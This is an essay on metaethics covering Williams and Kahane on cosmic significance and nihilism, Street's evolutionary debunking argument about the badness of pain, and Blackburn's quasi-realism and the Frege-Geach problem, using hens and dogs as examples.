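### Williams on the cosmic point of view

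In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams argued that it is a muddle to conclude that nothing really matters if there is no objective value. He distinguished failing a test of cosmic significance from recognising that there is no such test. In his view, people who feel that their lives fail the test are still imagining a cosmic point of view from which someone could judge them, and he thought Russell did this when he mourned human insignificance. Williams called the idea of absolute importance "a relic of a world not yet thoroughly disenchanted". Without it, he argued, our activities can have or lack significance only from our own point of view, and from there they plainly matter.

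Kahane objects that this conclusion needs a further premise about what "valuable" means. If the word means "an object of our concern", Williams is right, and things can be valuable without being objectively valuable. If it means "objectively valuable", then nothing is valuable in a universe without objective value, however much people care.

Kahane also thinks that Williams confuses the cosmic point of view with objective value. Taking the cosmic point of view means considering everything that exists, while the question of whether value is objective is about where value comes from. A subjectivist could consider the whole universe and judge how much humanity matters in it by the standard of human attitudes.

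The same gap affects a therapy that R. M. Hare once tried. A young Swiss guest of his had read the novelist Albert Camus and despaired because nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for. They agreed that people use it to express concern, and the guest admitted that he was concerned about many things. Hare reported that this ended the crisis. Kahane (2016), in *If Nothing Matters*, points out that the therapy depends on Hare's account of the word. If that account is wrong, the guest may have faced a valid argument:

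1. Nothing matters objectively.
2. For something to matter is for it to matter objectively.
3. So nothing matters.

Hare would reject the second premise, and realists reject the first. Few philosophers accept both, but Kahane thinks there are powerful arguments for each. Someone who is sure that agony matters can conclude that one of the premises is false. Kahane suggests that the fact that agony matters is better evidence against the first, because the second is about what a word means, which is hard to infer from that fact. Williams can still resist by defending a subjectivist account of the word, but he can't derive that account from the absence of a cosmic viewpoint.

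### What would follow if nothing mattered

Nihilism, as Kahane uses the term, is the view that nothing has final value and nobody has any reason to want, do or feel anything. If it is true, despair makes no sense, because the fact that nothing matters would not matter either and couldn't make the world any worse. Nobody would have a reason to end their life or to go on living. Mackie wrote that a lack of objective values is not a good reason to abandon "subjective concern". Kahane agrees, but adds that if there are no reasons at all, there is no reason to keep it either.

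Thomas Nagel and others have suggested that people who really believed that nothing matters would carry on much as before. Kahane thinks this is very unlikely. Someone who comes to believe that there are no witches stops believing that his neighbour is one. Similarly, someone who came to believe that nothing matters would stop believing that justice or friendship matters. People also tend to lose interest in things they no longer think worthwhile. A keen bird-watcher who decided that bird-watching was completely pointless would probably stop caring about it, and a convinced nihilist would think that everything was pointless.

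Kahane expects that basic drives, such as the aversion to pain, hunger and cold, would survive, but that moral principles and long-term projects probably would not. As an extreme possibility, he describes patients with abulia, a severe loss of will that follows some brain injuries. One patient could answer questions but would sit motionless for long periods, waiting for the next one. Another, after recovering from a similar condition, said that she hadn't spoken because she had nothing to say, that her mind had been empty, and that "nothing mattered". Kahane doesn't claim that a philosophical argument would have this effect.

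Kahane's prediction depends on how far people's concerns rest on beliefs about value. Many parents would probably keep loving their children whatever they concluded about value, because their love never depended on believing that children are valuable. He can accept some exceptions, since he claims only that many concerns would fade. The hen, which presumably has no beliefs about value, would keep avoiding pain.

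Kahane makes a practical argument modelled on Blaise Pascal's wager about God. If nihilism is true, nobody loses anything by rejecting it, but if it is false, people who believe it may stop caring about things that matter. So we have reason to avoid believing it, and even to avoid investigating whether it is true. This argument assumes that our present values are more likely to be roughly right than completely wrong, since otherwise acting on them might do more harm than ceasing to care. It also gives no evidence against nihilism, and many people will find it hard to give up a belief merely because holding it is risky.

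### The same universe for hens and humans

People sometimes argue that because nature is indifferent when predators eat their prey alive, we need not worry about the suffering of a hen. They usually assume that human suffering still matters, but none of the arguments from indifference justifies treating the two differently. If a life has value only when a cosmic mind cares about it, then without such a mind neither a farmer's life nor a hen's has value. Both are tiny compared with the universe, and an earthquake can kill either, whatever is good for them. If scientists can explain the hen's pain without appealing to objective badness, they can explain the farmer's toothache without it too.

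Hume's remark makes the man and the oyster equal only in their importance to the universe, which may be zero for both. They may still differ in importance in other ways. A person can consistently believe that humans have more value than hens, but must base that belief on some difference between them. Kahane finds that difference in human intelligence and what it makes possible, and treats this as a separate premise.

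Williams thought that people may give special weight to human beings, who are more important to us, but he did not claim that humans are more important absolutely. When he considered whether people may use insecticides, he rejected the idea that it is simply better for humans to flourish at the insects' expense, and he called insects "truly wonderful". The claim that humans are more important to us is about human attitudes, and the universe's indifference does not show that only human attitudes count.

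Benatar objected that if Kahane's account gives humans immense cosmic significance, it also gives toads impressive cosmic significance. Kahane accepted this and replied that if there is no life beyond the Earth, toads are among the few things in the universe that can feel anything. He added that people overlook how extraordinary that is because they live among so many other animals.

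## Evolution and the badness of pain

Natural selection shaped the creatures that judge what is good, but it operates without regard to what is good. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists cannot explain how those judgements came to be right. The paper has become a standard challenge to realism. Williamson (2021) writes in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* that he asked the editors of a handbook on moral realism for the best objections to the view, and they nominated Street's paper and two chapters of a book by Olson.

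### The Darwinian dilemma

Street begins with patterns in what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could have thought the reverse, for example that a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Biologists can explain why they don't. A creature that took danger as a reason to go ahead would run off cliffs, and one that took kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young, so neither would leave many descendants.

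Street thinks natural selection worked on older tendencies that humans share with other animals, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. People probably don't inherit beliefs such as "one ought to help those who help you". They can reflect on their inherited tendencies and reject some of them, but if the tendencies had been very different, the values they reached by reflecting would have been different too. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might have thought their own survival good only so far as it served the colony. Street admits that this history is partly speculative, and claims only what would follow if its outline is right.

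The argument can be put in five steps:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. If there are stance-independent truths about value, either selection pushed people's judgements towards them or it did not.
3. If it did not, most of those judgements are probably mistaken, unless people have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it did, this must be because grasping such truths helped our ancestors to reproduce, which is a poor scientific explanation.
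5. So realists must accept either scepticism about value or bad science.

To support the third step, Street compares people's values to a boat that sets out for Bermuda and drifts with the wind and tides. It might arrive, but only by chance. A realist may answer that people can correct their values by reasoning about them. Street replies that people can test a value only against other values they hold, and selection has influenced those too.

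On the fourth step, Parfit suggested to Street that selection favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street thinks a better explanation is that valuing certain things made our ancestors behave in ways that left more offspring, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children tended to care for them, and so had more surviving children. This explanation is simpler because it works whether or not parents really should care for their children. It also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group. Beliefs about predators are different, because nobody can explain why noticing predators helped our ancestors without supposing that there were predators.

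The same dilemma returns for a realist who identifies the badness of pain with how pain feels. Feelings are natural facts that creatures could have evolved to notice, but she still needs to know that badness is this natural fact and not some other one. Street points out that the realist would have to rely on her existing values to find out.

Street's constructivism avoids the dilemma because it makes value depend on valuing. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. Creatures then began to value things because those that valued tended to survive, not because they had recognised anything.

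### The belief that life is good

The belief that one's own life is good is among the easiest to explain by natural selection. Creatures that treated their survival as worth pursuing left more descendants than those that did not. Members of any surviving lineage would therefore tend to hold this belief, or a wordless forerunner of it, whether or not it was true. The fact that nearly everyone holds it is thus very weak evidence that it is true. Rolston's example of plants, which healed their wounds long before people existed, is no better evidence, because selection explains the healing too.

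None of this shows that life is not good. Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality* that explaining where a belief came from can remove the justification for it but can't show that it is false. He imagines cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they believe he is great only because someone brainwashed them. They no longer have any reason to think him great, although he might be.

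Evolution less obviously undermines the belief that every living thing has value, since respecting trees probably did little to help our ancestors survive or reproduce. But people who reach that belief by generalising from the value of their own lives rely on a belief that selection explains. Regan's argument has a similar weakness, because it starts from the conviction that infants matter, and selection would have favoured creatures that protected their young whether or not infants had value.

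The argument also counts against ranking human life above other life. Street argues that people tend to think killing a human being is much more serious than killing an animal or a plant because ancestors who thought so reproduced more successfully. A realist therefore can't use her argument to dismiss the value of a hen's life while taking the special value of human life for granted.

### What someone in agony knows

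Pain is the realist's strongest case. In *The limits of objectivity*, Nagel imagines people taken to hospital with severe burns. One of them understands why each patient's pain gives that patient a reason to take a painkiller. But he asks how his groaning neighbour's pain could give anybody else a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller, a question Nagel calls "crazy".

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argues that when I perceive that my pain is bad, what I perceive need not include the thought that the pain is mine. The natural judgement is "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it." In *Mind and Cosmos*, he writes that people can generalise from "the evident disvalue of my own suffering" to the suffering of other creatures. In *Strangers to ourselves*, Delon writes that Parfit also held that suffering is bad in itself, both for the sufferer and impersonally.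 Delon criticises this view with arguments drawn from Friedrich Nietzsche.

If a woman with a burned hand is directly aware that her pain is bad, she doesn't need a theory to find this out. A realist can then accept that evolution explains why burns hurt and still hold that anyone in pain can tell that it is bad.

### Two definitions of pain

Street replies with a second dilemma. She considers only the claim that a creature's pain gives that creature a reason to stop it, because this is the easiest one for a realist to defend. She argues that realism fails even here, however the realist defines pain.

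If pain is just the sensation that usually comes with cuts, burns and broken bones, a creature could have it without minding it. This seems to happen to some patients, who say after certain drugs or operations that they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. Street imagines a man with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. He has good reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk. But a realist who defines pain this way must say that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to get rid of it, which is hard to believe.

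The definition has a second problem. If creatures could have liked the sensation, natural selection explains why nearly all of them dislike it. A creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants. People would therefore have come to think the sensation was bad whether or not it was.

Alternatively, a sensation counts as pain only if the creature that has it is averse to it. The creature need not think about the sensation or have words for it, so a hen can be in pain. Street compares "pain" to the phrase "Juliet's beloved", which refers to Romeo himself, but only because Juliet loves him. The man with the broken leg is no longer a problem, because what he feels after taking the drug is not pain. But the badness of pain then depends at least partly on the creature's aversion, which is an attitude.

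How much this weakens the realist's position is disputable. Street herself notes that realists can accept that Hitler's depravity depended on his values. They insist only that, given those values, he was depraved whatever anyone thought about it. Similarly, a realist could say that the hen's pain is bad because the hen is averse to it, and would be bad even if every human thought a hen's aversions unimportant. By Tropman's test, however, this badness would still not be objective.

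Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, raises a related difficulty. If dependence on such attitudes were enough to refute realism, someone who thinks people should always satisfy as many preferences as possible could not be a realist, even if she thought this principle held regardless of anyone's attitudes. Street therefore needs to show that attitudes also make it true that a creature's aversion makes its pain bad, which her argument about the definition of pain doesn't show by itself.

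Direct awareness of pain may not be enough to show that it is bad. Kahane finds it plausible that pain is bad because of how it feels, but distinguishes being aware of how it feels from being aware that it is bad. If realists are right that pain's badness is a necessary truth, it is unclear how introspection could reveal it. Natural selection would also have disposed people to believe that their pain is bad whenever they felt it, so they can't be confident that the belief comes from introspection alone.

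### Whether hatred of pain came first

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, doubts that selection can easily explain the belief that pain is bad. An animal that already hates pain has a strong motive to avoid injury and gains little from also having the belief. The debunker therefore has to explain the hatred, and Bramble proposes reversing the usual explanation.

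Perhaps injury was originally painless, but early creatures already hated whatever pain they happened to feel. If random mutations then made injury painful for some creatures, they would have avoided injury more successfully than their rivals. On this account, selection made injury painful, but creatures hated pain because it was bad, not because of selection. Bramble quotes the philosopher Irwin Goldstein, who wrote that "creatures of elementary intelligence are still capable of elementary insights."

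Bramble admits that our hatred of pain and pain's link with injury might instead have evolved together, in which case the debunking argument would succeed. He thinks this unlikely because any feeling could then have played pain's role, whereas pain seems to deserve hatred in a way that other unwanted things do not. This is weak evidence, because a creature with a powerful built-in aversion to a feeling would probably find that the feeling seemed to deserve it. Bramble's account also requires the badness of pain to have influenced very simple animals, and he doesn't explain how it could have.

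### Impartial concern

Some realists, such as De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, instead defend Sidgwick's principle that each person should give another's good as much weight as their own. Our ancestors would have gained nothing by believing this, since acting on it would have diverted food and effort from their own families to strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people came to accept it through reason, which helped our ancestors solve practical problems and then allowed their descendants to grasp truths that were of no use for survival.

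Street had already considered whether people's grasp of value might be a by-product of some other ability, as their grasp of astrophysics is. She thinks detecting independent truths about value would take a specialised capacity, which is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen by accident. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that detecting them takes only the general capacity to reason.

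Kahane finds a larger gap, which is that the principle requires people to be impartial about what is good for individuals but does not specify what that is. If selection undermines the belief that pain is bad, the principle gives no guidance about the hen. He suggests that the beliefs about well-being best able to survive the removal of evolutionary influence include the view that the good life consists of ascetic philosophical contemplation or celibate communion with God. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that the badness of pain is also evident to reason. But parents could then say the same of their special duty to their own children, and the argument for impartiality would fail. Singer has told Kahane that he would be inclined to give up realism if he could not answer the evolutionary argument.

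Later writers also doubt that impartial concern is uniquely secure against debunking. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that impartial concern is open to debunking too. Crisp (2025), in a paper with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, argues that egoism can resist debunking at least as well as impartial concern can. Selection favours concern for oneself and one's relatives, which is neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality. A belief's usefulness also doesn't discredit it, since mathematical ability is useful but people are still justified in believing that 7 + 5 = 12.

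Even so, Crisp now leans towards impartiality. He imagines a planet of rational beings who throw away value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give their own good no special weight. The first group seems easier to accuse of irrationality. But he also thinks when equally capable philosophers disagree, they should suspend judgement about who is right.

### Third factors

Several realists think that the same fact makes a value judgement both useful for reproduction and true. Philosophers call this a third-factor account. Low pressure similarly explains both a falling barometer and the storm that follows, although neither causes the other. Berker traces the idea to Robert Nozick, who suggested in 1981 that helping one's children is right because of the same features that make it spread one's genes.

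Knut Skarsaune applied this approach to pain. As Kahane explains, Skarsaune argues that if pain is bad, selection led creatures to a true belief by disposing them to think it bad, even though it did not favour an ability to detect value. If pain is not bad, people are seriously mistaken about value, but they would be mistaken whether or not anyone had thought of an evolutionary argument.

In *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, Rossi and Tappolet (2016) argue more generally that what helps a creature survive and reproduce usually benefits it too. For example, fear of snakes kept our ancestors alive, and nobody can fare well without being alive. They think someone who denied any such connection would no longer be talking about well-being.

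According to Berker's lecture notes, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), Street objects that these replies assume what they are supposed to prove. The realist assumes that pain is bad and then observes that selection led people to think so. Parfit replies that nobody could meet Street's demand for a defence that makes no assumptions about what is good. He compares this to asking someone to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time, which would be impossible even if the clock were right.

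Street thinks that people can defend their eyesight better than their value judgements, because creatures that could see solid objects avoided colliding with them and so survived more often. Berker answers that biologists rely on their senses to establish this account. He compares the defence to a book of unknown origin about a lost period of history, which includes a story about people carefully checking such books and destroying the inaccurate ones. The story gives readers no reason to trust the book. Berker concludes that it is hard to defend any of our most basic ways of forming beliefs without relying on it, and not just value judgements. Street can still say that the best explanation of eyesight requires objects to exist, while her explanation of value judgements doesn't require independent values to exist.

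### What evolution shows about mind-dependence

Even if every step of Street's argument is sound, it does not establish that value depends on attitudes. Berker points out that it leaves two possibilities. Either value depends on attitudes, or it doesn't and people know very little about it. Street dismisses the second as implausible, but she doesn't argue that it is false.

Berker also thinks she misses a possibility in the fourth step. She assumes that selection could have pushed people towards independent truths only if grasping those truths was itself useful, but a third factor could have produced the same match.

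Berker's other objection is that Street's own view faces the same challenge. On her constructivism, a farmer's judgements about his own reasons are likely to be right, because they help determine what his reasons are. But his judgements about a neighbour's reasons are true only if they fit the neighbour's values, and nothing about how his own values evolved guarantees that. He could find out what his neighbour values and apply constructivism to it, but Berker argues that people can defend constructivism only by using judgements that selection may also have influenced.

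Street replies that even an alien investigator with entirely different values could work out that value depends on attitudes. Berker thinks this reply shows that evolution has little to do with the argument, because such an alien need not have evolved at all. An alien might also be more certain that a Caligula with coherent values has no good reason to torture people than it is of anything in Street's argument. It would then have grounds to reject her conclusion.

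Berker recommends that realists treat different beliefs differently. They can say that selection pushed people away from the truth about some things, such as whether incest is wrong in itself, and towards the truth about others, such as whether pain is to be avoided. This is a reasonable reply to the original dilemma, but it requires realists to defend each belief separately, and the belief that life is good in itself is harder to defend than the belief that pain is bad.

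### Realism about suffering but not about life

People in agony seem to be aware of something bad, but nobody seems to be aware in the same way that being alive is good. People enjoy food, company and warmth, and may call this enjoying life, but someone under deep anaesthetic is alive and enjoys nothing. A third-factor account of life's value would have to assume that survival is good, which is the belief in doubt. The link that Rossi and Tappolet describe falls short of that assumption, because it makes being alive a condition of faring well, not something good for its own sake.

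If only the badness of pain escapes Street's argument, then the hen's pain is bad whatever anyone thinks about it, but there is no similar reason to believe that it is good that the hen is alive, or that a rosebush or a forest has value in itself. On this bleak view, a realist would have grounds to think a world with one toothache is worse than a lifeless world, but no grounds to think a world of contented hens is better than a lifeless one. She would probably want to add that pleasure is good. Street thinks her argument about pain works equally well against pleasure, so a realist who can answer it for pain can probably answer it for pleasure too. Lives would then have value because of what creatures feel during them.

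Even this realism may not give the farmer a reason to help. Street's argument about pain concerns the sufferer's own reasons. Even if the hen's pain is bad for the hen, that gives the farmer a reason only if Nagel is right about the burns patients or something like Sidgwick's principle is true. Kahane thinks many people, forced to choose, would rather give up both realism and strict impartiality than stop believing that pain is bad. Nagel was willing to question evolutionary theory instead.

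## Expressivism and the wrongness of kicking dogs

Someone who gives up realism because of Street's argument need not accept her view that value depends on valuing. Expressivists think that realists and subjectivists share a mistake, which is to treat "the hen's pain is bad" as a description, either of the pain or of somebody's attitude to it. On their view, a person who says this is voicing an attitude. Many people take expressivism to show that life has no value of its own:

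1. To call a life valuable is to voice an attitude towards it.
2. Attitudes do not describe anything.
3. So a life has no value until someone has that attitude.

The conclusion does not follow, because both premises are about what speakers do, not about what makes a life valuable. Someone who says that a pond is frozen expresses a belief, but the pond can freeze without anyone believing that it has. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, borrows a similar comparison from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. For expressivists, "lying is wrong" is related to disapproval of lying in the same way that "grass is green" is related to the belief that grass is green.

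A defender of the argument may answer that the comparison is unfair because beliefs describe things and attitudes don't. But this difference shows only that people who call a life valuable aren't describing it. To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that attitudes make lives valuable. That premise is subjectivism, which expressivists reject.

The conclusion is also a claim about value, so by the first premise, anyone who asserts it is voicing an attitude, perhaps indifference to any life that nobody cares about. A person can accept both premises without feeling that indifference.

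Some people reach the same conclusion from the idea that we project our feelings onto the world. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism*, Jane sees two youths hurting a cat. She disapproves, projects this emotion onto what she sees, and judges the act impermissible. This is an account of what causes her judgement. It doesn't even imply expressivism, because projecting the emotion could lead her to believe that the act is impermissible, and that belief could be her moral judgement.

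### From Ayer to Blackburn and Gibbard

Ayer held that moral judgements express feelings and so cannot be true or false. In the 1950s Hare developed prescriptivism, the view that moral judgements are more like commands. On this view, a woman who says that kicking dogs is wrong is telling everyone, herself included, not to kick them. She must also be willing to say the same about any case that is alike in the relevant respects, even an imaginary one in which she is the dog. People can therefore reason about moral judgements, because a person may find that she isn't willing to prescribe the same thing in every such case. Hare's view later influenced Singer.

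Allan Gibbard proposed in 1990 that to judge an act wrong is to accept norms that forbid it. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin describe this attitude as including an intention to follow the norms, a disposition to encourage others to follow them, and a tendency to feel anger or guilt when someone breaks them. Gibbard later described moral judgements as a kind of planning. These states last longer than a burst of feeling and are easier to criticise as inconsistent.

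Blackburn developed quasi-realism to explain why people still talk about morality as if they were describing something, and to justify their doing so. In a 2002 interview, *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*, he says he chose the name because the programme begins with an emotivist account of moralising, although people talk as if there were a truth to be found. If he succeeded, an expressivist could sincerely say that the hen's pain would be bad even if nobody cared about it.

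### The Frege–Geach problem

Expressivism has a well-known difficulty with sentences in which nobody voices the attitude. Suppose someone argues:

1. If hurting a hen for fun is wrong, then paying someone to hurt a hen for fun is wrong.
2. Hurting a hen for fun is wrong.
3. So paying someone to hurt a hen for fun is wrong.

This is clearly a good argument. But someone can accept the first line without disapproving of hurting hens, just as they can say "if it rains, the match is off" without believing that it will rain. So "hurting a hen for fun is wrong" expresses disapproval in the second line but not in the first. If the sentence's meaning is the attitude it expresses, its meaning seems to change between the two lines. The argument would then be no better than one that uses "bank" to mean a riverbank in one line and a business in the next. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem,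 after Peter Geach, who published it in the 1960s, and the logician Gottlob Frege, whose work he drew on.

Blackburn thinks people use "if" sentences like the argument's first line to examine how their attitudes fit together. In 2023 he returned to the problem in *An Ethical Dialogue*, a short dialogue between a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist who speaks for him. The quasi-realist imagines a politician who thinks he must not lie but may break promises. We can criticise this "fracture" in his attitudes by saying that if lying is wrong, so is breaking promises. Likewise, someone who accepts the argument's first two lines but happily pays others to hurt hens has attitudes that don't fit together.

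This explains what is wrong with the person, but it may not explain why the argument is valid, because attitudes can form an ugly or unstable combination without being contradictory. Expressivists also need an account of "not". A farmer who has never thought about hens doesn't disapprove of hurting them, but he doesn't think that hurting them is not wrong either. To think that, he must have a further attitude, which Streumer calls toleration. Toleration must conflict with disapproval as strictly as believing that it is raining conflicts with believing that it is not. Philosophers disagree about whether expressivists must explain this conflict or may simply assume it.

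According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blackburn has tried both a fast and a slow solution. In the fast one, he argues that we can call moral sentences true because "it is true that stealing is wrong" adds nothing to "stealing is wrong". Ordinary logic then applies to them as it does to any other sentences that can be true. In the slow one, he builds a special logic for attitudes, piece by piece. The fast solution alone looks too easy, because the critic wanted to know how a sentence that voices an attitude could behave like one that states a fact.

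If the problem has no solution, expressivism is probably false. If expressivism is false, the argument that uses it to show that life has no value has a false first premise.

### Blackburn's four steps

Blackburn most needs to deal with the sentence "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it", which many people think expressivists must accept. Berker's *Quasi-Dependence* (2020) divides Blackburn's treatment of it into four steps.

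1. He takes the sentence to mean the same as "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong".
2. He uses his account of "if" sentences to identify the state of mind that this second sentence voices. Roughly, it is a willingness to let the verdict on kicking dogs vary with people's feelings about it.
3. He uses his account of "not" to identify the state of mind of someone who denies the sentence. In one version, which Streumer describes, this person disapproves of kicking dogs even in circumstances where nobody disapproves of it.
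4. He argues that both the sentence and its denial are moral claims, and he denies the sentence because he finds the attitude behind it repugnant.

The fourth step, surprisingly, is to treat "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" as a bad moral claim rather than a theory about morality. Blackburn thinks it is what someone might say if they believed a change of fashion could make kicking dogs acceptable. He writes that "talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing". Someone who wants to know whether kicking a dog is wrong should find out what it does to the dog, not what people think of it.

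Blackburn can treat the conclusion of the argument about life in the same way. "A hen's life has no value until someone values it" expresses an attitude, and an expressivist who cares about hens will reject it. Another expressivist, who cares only about lives that somebody already values, could accept it without misunderstanding the theory. Expressivism therefore supports neither side on whether the hen's life has inherent value.

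### Is there another way to read the sentence?

Critics have mostly attacked the fourth step. They accept that Blackburn can deny the sentence as an ethical claim, but think it also has an external reading, as a claim about what morality is. On that reading, they say, an expressivist must agree that wrongness depends on disapproval, because her theory includes nothing else for it to depend on.

Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, asks why so many people would misread the sentence if Blackburn were right. Most philosophers who study the question, and apparently many people with no training in philosophy, treat the independence of morality from our minds as a claim about the nature of morality. Sun thinks that realists can easily explain why expressivists disagree, since expressivism has no room for such a claim and expressivists need a substitute.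 Expressivists have no similar explanation for the mistake they attribute to realists. If the claim were only a moral one, realists could accept it as such without giving up anything.

Sun also imagines a catastrophe that changes all of a group's moral views. As long as these people take their new views seriously, we would expect them still to believe that right and wrong don't depend on what they think. If that belief were just another moral view, it should have changed with the rest. An expressivist can answer that the belief is special because nobody could think morally without it, but Sun doubts that this explains the intuition.

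How people ordinarily understand a claim is some evidence of what it means, but it isn't decisive, because people often misjudge what they are doing when they speak. Expressivists also have a reply that doesn't depend on who has misread the sentence. Suppose the external reading exists and concerns facts of the kind realists believe in. Expressivists think there are no such facts, so they don't think such facts depend on our attitudes. On the external reading, they should say that the wrongness of kicking dogs is neither dependent on attitudes nor independent of them.

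This reply requires conceding that, in one sense, the realist's claim of independence is not true. But the argument that a life has no value until someone values it still fails. If "value" means a fact of the realist's kind, expressivists think that a life lacks it even after someone values it.

### What "because" means

Berker thinks the problem starts earlier, with Blackburn's first step. "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" doesn't mean the same as "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong".

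His counterexample, adapted from Michael DePaul, uses a simple form of utilitarianism. Suppose that people are required to do whatever produces the most happiness, and that freeing the caged hen would do so. If freeing the hen didn't produce the most happiness, it wouldn't be required, and if it weren't required, it wouldn't produce the most happiness. Freeing the hen is required because it produces the most happiness, but its being required isn't why it produces the most happiness. The "if" relation holds in both directions and the "because" relation in only one, so they can't be the same.

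Blackburn could fall back on the weaker claim that the "because" sentence implies the "if" sentence, which would still let him reject the "because" sentence by rejecting the "if" sentence. Berker doubts even this, since one thing can have two sufficient explanations. A kick might be wrong because it hurts the dog and also because the kicker had promised not to do it. It would then be wrong because it hurts the dog, even though it would still have been wrong if it hadn't.

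The gap affects far more than the sentence about disapproval. Without an account of "because", quasi-realists can't explain what people mean when they say that keeping the hen in a cage is wrong because it causes her pain. This is a serious omission, since ethics consists largely of claims about what makes acts right or wrong.

Berker proposes a repair that relies on two uses of "because". The word can introduce what makes something so, as in "the banner is red because it is crimson", or someone's reason, as in "he went to the store because there was a sale". Expressivists already accept that people have attitudes for reasons, so they can use the second kind of "because" to explain the first. When a woman says that kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain, she voices disapproval of kicking dogs, based on her belief that it causes them pain.

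On the repaired account, "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" expresses disapproval based on a belief about our own disapproval. Someone with that attitude is attending to us and not to the dog. A quasi-realist can oppose it as firmly as Blackburn opposed the earlier attitude, so Blackburn can still deny the claim, though not for his original reason.

Berker thinks one problem remains. A realist can say, "I disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong." On the usual expressivist account, believing that kicking dogs is wrong is the same as disapproving of it. The sentence would then mean that the speaker disapproves of kicking dogs because she disapproves of kicking dogs, which is plainly not what anyone means.

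Gibbard and Gideon Rosen both suggested to Berker that nobody should say this, and that people should instead give the features that make the act wrong, such as the dog's pain. That seems like good advice, but as Berker replies, quasi-realists still have to explain what the sentence would mean if someone did say it. His objection shows that quasi-realists have not yet explained everything realists say, but not that they must make wrongness depend on disapproval.

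### Street's charge

In 2011 Street argued that quasi-realists face a dilemma. If they say that value is independent of our attitudes, they face the evolutionary challenge she had raised for realists. If they don't, they give up their view's supposed advantage over older kinds of expressivism.

The charge is awkward for Blackburn because he presses a similar challenge against realists. In the 2023 dialogue, he has the quasi-realist say that moral feelings evolved because they help people care for and trust one another. It is harder to see what our ancestors would have gained from accurate beliefs about independent moral properties. He suggests that people may have evolved to get such properties completely wrong.

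Sun, though a critic of quasi-realism, thinks Street's charge doesn't apply to it. When a quasi-realist says that the badness of the hen's pain doesn't depend on our attitudes, she is only opposing the practice of forming moral views by consulting one's own attitudes. She isn't claiming that the pain has some extra feature for our judgements to detect, so she doesn't have to explain how natural selection could have enabled us to detect it.

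This answers part of the charge. But a quasi-realist who says that the hen's pain would be bad whatever anyone thought must also say that creatures who evolved to enjoy others' pain would be wrong about it. Street can then ask why our own ancestors were lucky enough to evolve the right attitudes. The natural reply is that selection made people sympathetic and sympathy is the right response to pain. Like the third-factor accounts that realists offer, this reply assumes a judgement about value to defend our judgements about value. Quasi-realists probably do no worse than realists here, but if they speak of independence as sincerely as realists do, it's hard to see why they would do much better.

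### Valuing nature for its own sake

Schwenkenbecher and Rubin ask which kinds of value expressivists can attribute to nature. Final value is the easiest to attribute. On one expressivist account, judging that a forest has final value is valuing it for its own sake. On another, it is accepting norms that require people to value it that way. Many people have such attitudes towards forests, so expressivists can say that forests have final value.

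They can also speak of intrinsic value in Moore's sense. Someone who judges that the forest has such value values it for its own sake because of its non-relational features. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin doubt that defenders of nature should insist on this narrower kind of value. Being untouched by humans is a relation to humans, so if only intrinsic value counted, being untouched could not be a reason to protect an ecosystem over an engineered copy.

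Value that does not depend on valuers is the harder case. A critic may say that expressivism implies that forests would have had no value if humans had never cared about them. The expressivist replies, as Blackburn does about dogs, that agreeing with the critic's claim would mean accepting a norm of valuing forests only if people already value them. Someone who loves forests is unlikely to accept that norm, because her own norms require people to protect forests whether or not anyone cares about them.

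Constructivists can copy this reply up to a point by rigidifying, as some subjectivists do. If the norms that people would actually accept on reflection protect forests unconditionally, a constructivist can deny that forests would be worthless if nobody cared about them. But she still holds that facts about what people are disposed to accept make such claims true, so Schwenkenbecher and Rubin conclude that she may have to give up objective value. An expressivist avoids this because she explains only what people are doing when they make value claims, not what makes those claims true.

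Animals may pose a further difficulty for some constructivists. If moral truths come from a contract between beings who can deliberate, it isn't obvious how anyone could owe duties directly to a hen. Korsgaard tries to solve this problem by distinguishing those who make the moral law from those it protects.

These results concern what people can say consistently. They don't give someone who doesn't value a forest a reason to start, and an expressivist who cares only about human beings could use the same methods to say that forests have no final value. The result about objective value is less secure than the others, because it depends on the disputed view that claims of independence are moral claims. Critics who accept the external reading will say that the expressivist has affirmed something that only sounds like objective value.

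### What still separates the quasi-realist from the realist

If quasi-realists can say nearly everything that realists say, it becomes hard to tell the two apart. Ayer's view didn't have this problem. As Schwarz points out in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism* (2025), old-fashioned expressivists refuse even to say that it is true that eating people is wrong. Blackburn accepts that it is true, and he also says that eating people has the property of being wrong, that this doesn't depend on our attitudes, and that people can recognise it.

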